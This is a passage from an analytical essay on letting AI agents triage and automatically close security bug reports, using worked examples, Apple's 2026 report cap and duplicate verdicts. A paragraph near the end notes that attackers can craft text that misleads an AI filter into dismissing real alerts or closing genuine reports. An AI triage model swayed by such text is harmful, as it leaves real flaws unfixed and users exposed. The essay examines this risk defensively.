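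ROI AI (2026), a company that reports flaws, replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that filtering reports with agents is "both trivial and extremely effective". It had seen little evidence of a duplicate problem, because one large project had rejected none of the company's dozen or so reports. ROI AI wrote from a sales address and gave no measurements, and a dozen reports from one sender are weak evidence about a queue with hundreds of senders. But it also suggested that repeated reports are a good reason to fix a flaw sooner. A filter that closes duplicates could count them and move the original up the queue.

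A day later in the same discussion, Walton (2026) was more cautious. Walton liked the idea of using models for first assessments and for removing duplicates, but only in projects with thorough software tests, because people will sometimes supervise the AI very little. While such tests can catch a bad patch, they can't detect a wrongly closed report, because closing a report changes no code.

### A careful reviewer or an overloaded queue?

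Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the filter with different alternatives. A filter that misses one genuine flaw in ten looks reckless if an engineer would otherwise read every report carefully, but it may look good if many reports would otherwise never be read.

The online shop example shows how much the comparison matters. Suppose the shop's 1,000 reports, which contain 50 new and genuine flaws, all arrive in one month. The engineers can read only 600 of them but recognise every genuine flaw they read. As before, the filter picks out 500 reports, five of them genuine.

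| What the shop does | Genuine flaws found | Still waiting | Wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires enough people to read everything | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads 600 reports in order of arrival | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Lets the filter close 500, reads the rest and rechecks 100 closures | 46 | 0 | 4 |
| Lets the filter put the same 500 last and reads the first 600 | 46 | 4 | 0 |

Automatic closure does far better here than reading in order of arrival, at least in the first month. However, the shop may still get to the reports in its backlog, while it may never reopen the ones it wrongly closed. If it read the backlog the following month, the 20 waiting flaws would each have stayed open for one extra month, or 20 months in total. The four flaws in wrongly closed reports would reach the same total after five months.

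In the last two rows, the filter and the amount of work are the same, and the engineers find the same number of flaws. The benefit therefore comes from the filter's sorting, and its advantage over an overloaded queue does not by itself justify automatic closure. A programme can get the same benefit without letting the filter close any reports.

Unlike ranking a report low, closing it gives the researcher a decision she can object to. If a team ranks reports and leaves 400 unread each month, it has 4,800 after a year and will probably never read most of them, and the researchers who sent those get no answer. But closing a report also removes it from the list that engineers could return to in a quieter month.

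The shop could also hire somebody. At half an hour each, the 400 unread reports would take 200 hours a month, a little more than one full-time job. This may be impossible for a volunteer project. When a large company calls its queue overloaded, the overload is usually partly a result of how many people it chose to employ on it.

### What happened at Apple

A case from Apple in summer 2026 is about a limit on submissions, though it may look like evidence that a flood of reports can hide a serious flaw even when people review every report. Press accounts disagree about important details.

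9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* relays a Financial Times story. In June, Apple introduced a limit on open reports, with a 30-day wait for anyone who reached it. Bynario, a company with seven employees, had sent five reports that year when Apple blocked it from submitting more. Its unreported findings included a chain of flaws that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Apple contacted Bynario because of the newspaper's reporting.

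TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* and Ticong both identify the blocked finding as CVE-2026-43760, a flaw in Screen Sharing, the feature that lets someone use a Mac from another computer. TechRadar adds that Bynario reached the limit by submitting more than 50 bugs in three weeks, but that seems to be how many it had found, not how many it submitted.

The dates make this identification doubtful. A timeline in *No Country for Old Passwords*, by the security research company Calif, shows that Apple received reports of CVE-2026-43760 before 27 July and fixed it on 27 July. Yet on 2 August, IT之家's *因AI生成大量低质漏洞报告，苹果限制安全研究人员漏洞提交数量* (2026) said Apple was still reviewing what Bynario had been unable to submit.

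Bynario published its own article about the Screen Sharing flaw on 29 July. In *Inside the screensharingd bugs*, Fitzl writes that the article explained the flaw and complained that Apple had understated the danger. Fitzl's summary doesn't mention a delay, so the blocked finding may have been a different flaw. Nobody has shown how long the limit delayed its fix.

In either case, Apple refused the report before it entered the queue. According to IT之家, AI helps sort the reports, but a person still confirms every one that Apple accepts. Apple kept its human reviewers and gave them fewer reports to read. But a limit on open reports is also a crude filter, because it ignores what a report contains, which even an error-prone model would consider.

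Apple replies that researchers can ask for a higher limit at any time. Chambers, in *Capping bug bounty submissions is the wrong response*, objects that attackers face no such limit and that Apple should improve its triage instead. The case supports Chambers on one point, which is that a promise to have a person review every report covers only the reports researchers are allowed to submit. It doesn't show that Bynario's finding would have reached a reviewer under automatic closure, since a filter might have closed the report.

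Researchers also distrust Apple's duplicate verdicts. *No Bounty for Mysk* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the researchers known as Mysk, who reported a macOS flaw in October 2025. Apple fixed it in March 2026, told them their report was a duplicate and paid them nothing. Mysk found this hard to believe because the flaw had existed in every earlier version of macOS, yet two people had supposedly found it at about the same time.

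Such coincidences do happen. Apple credited three researchers with CVE-2026-43760, though they were working after AI tools had made flaws easier to find. It isn't known whether a model played any part in the verdict on Mysk's report. Apple fixed the flaw, so its customers were safe even if the label was wrong. But Mysk has stopped reporting to Apple's bounty programme, the kind of loss Ellis expects wrong verdicts to cause.

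### Why equal accuracy doesn't settle the question

Lee's claim that agents match analysts may well be true for clear-cut reports, but two reviewers with the same score can do very different amounts of damage.

Suppose 100 reports describe genuine flaws, ten of them critical, and the analysts and the filter each wrongly close ten of the 100. If the analysts' mistakes are spread evenly, they close about one critical report, whereas a filter that errs mainly on flaws that are hard to recognise from a short description might close six. Elastic's system had an overall score that looked respectable, but it made too many mistakes on one type of flaw. Lee gives no breakdown by severity, so HackerOne's customers can't tell whether its agents have a similar weakness.

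A filter may also repeat its mistakes. Suppose three people report the same serious flaw, and each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong. Three analysts whose mistakes are unrelated would wrongly close all three reports in 1 of every 1,000 such cases, while a filter that makes the same mistake every time would do so in 100. The real gap is smaller, because analysts share guidelines and read one another's decisions, and models don't always give the same answer.

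Repeated mistakes matter more on a platform, where one agent may work for many programmes. If the agent misjudges one type of flaw, it could close reports of that flaw at many companies in the same week. The platform can correct the agent once for every programme, which is quicker than retraining every analyst, but only after somebody notices the mistake.

A filter's accuracy on ordinary reports is also weak evidence of how it behaves when someone tries to mislead it. In Canale's experiments, an adaptive attacker got even a current model to dismiss some alerts about real attacks. Defenders of automatic closure can answer that people are easy to mislead too, as Elastic's experience with framing and Bono's email study show.

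This answer is partly right, but a text that fools one analyst may not fool the next, while a filter is likely to keep making the same mistake until somebody changes it.

Restricting the agents to clear-cut reports doesn't remove the problem either. HackerOne's agent closes a report when it has enough information and confidence, so the model helps decide which reports are clear-cut. A report that misleads the model may also distort the model's confidence.

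### Which reports are safe to close?

A programme could let a model close a report without a person only when the decision rests on facts that are easy to check. For example, Elastic's products are open source, so their code and version numbers are already public. A report that only reveals them doesn't describe a vulnerability, and a model could close it with little risk.

Other categories look just as safe to close automatically, but closing every report in them would miss real vulnerabilities. About 40% of the denial-of-service (making a system unavailable) reports Elastic receives involve flooding a system with thousands of requests. Elastic considers those out of scope, but it accepts reports that a single request can crash a server. Several of its features also send requests to other servers by design, which is a vulnerability only if someone can bypass a security restriction or trigger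 the requests without the necessary permission.

Duplicates are a poor choice for automatic closure because the label doesn't indicate how serious a flaw is. Two serious flaws can also look similar, as they did in Screen Sharing. Apple's July update fixed a flaw, different from the one Bynario had reported, that let an attacker log in over the network without a password. According to Calif, a second flaw in the same source file also let an attacker log in without a password, but it had a different cause. The July update didn't fix it, and Apple had to issue an emergency update on 6 August.

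Fitzl writes that by 12 August the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was reporting attacks that used the second flaw. In every reported case, the attacker had gained full control of the Mac and installed software that mines cryptocurrency. These accounts contain no sign that Apple confused the two flaws, but a filter that compared only the affected feature and the symptom could easily have marked a report of the second as a duplicate of the first.

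HackerOne's remaining defence is that people can reverse a closure. This makes automatic closure much easier to justify when somebody notices a wrong closure quickly. But an attacker could still use the flaw before the report is reopened.

That time can be short once a fix is public, because anyone can see from the fix which code to examine. Calif's researchers compared Apple's software before and after the updates and had working attacks on both login flaws within about four hours. A programme that closes duplicates automatically could reduce this risk by retesting the linked reports before it releases a fix.
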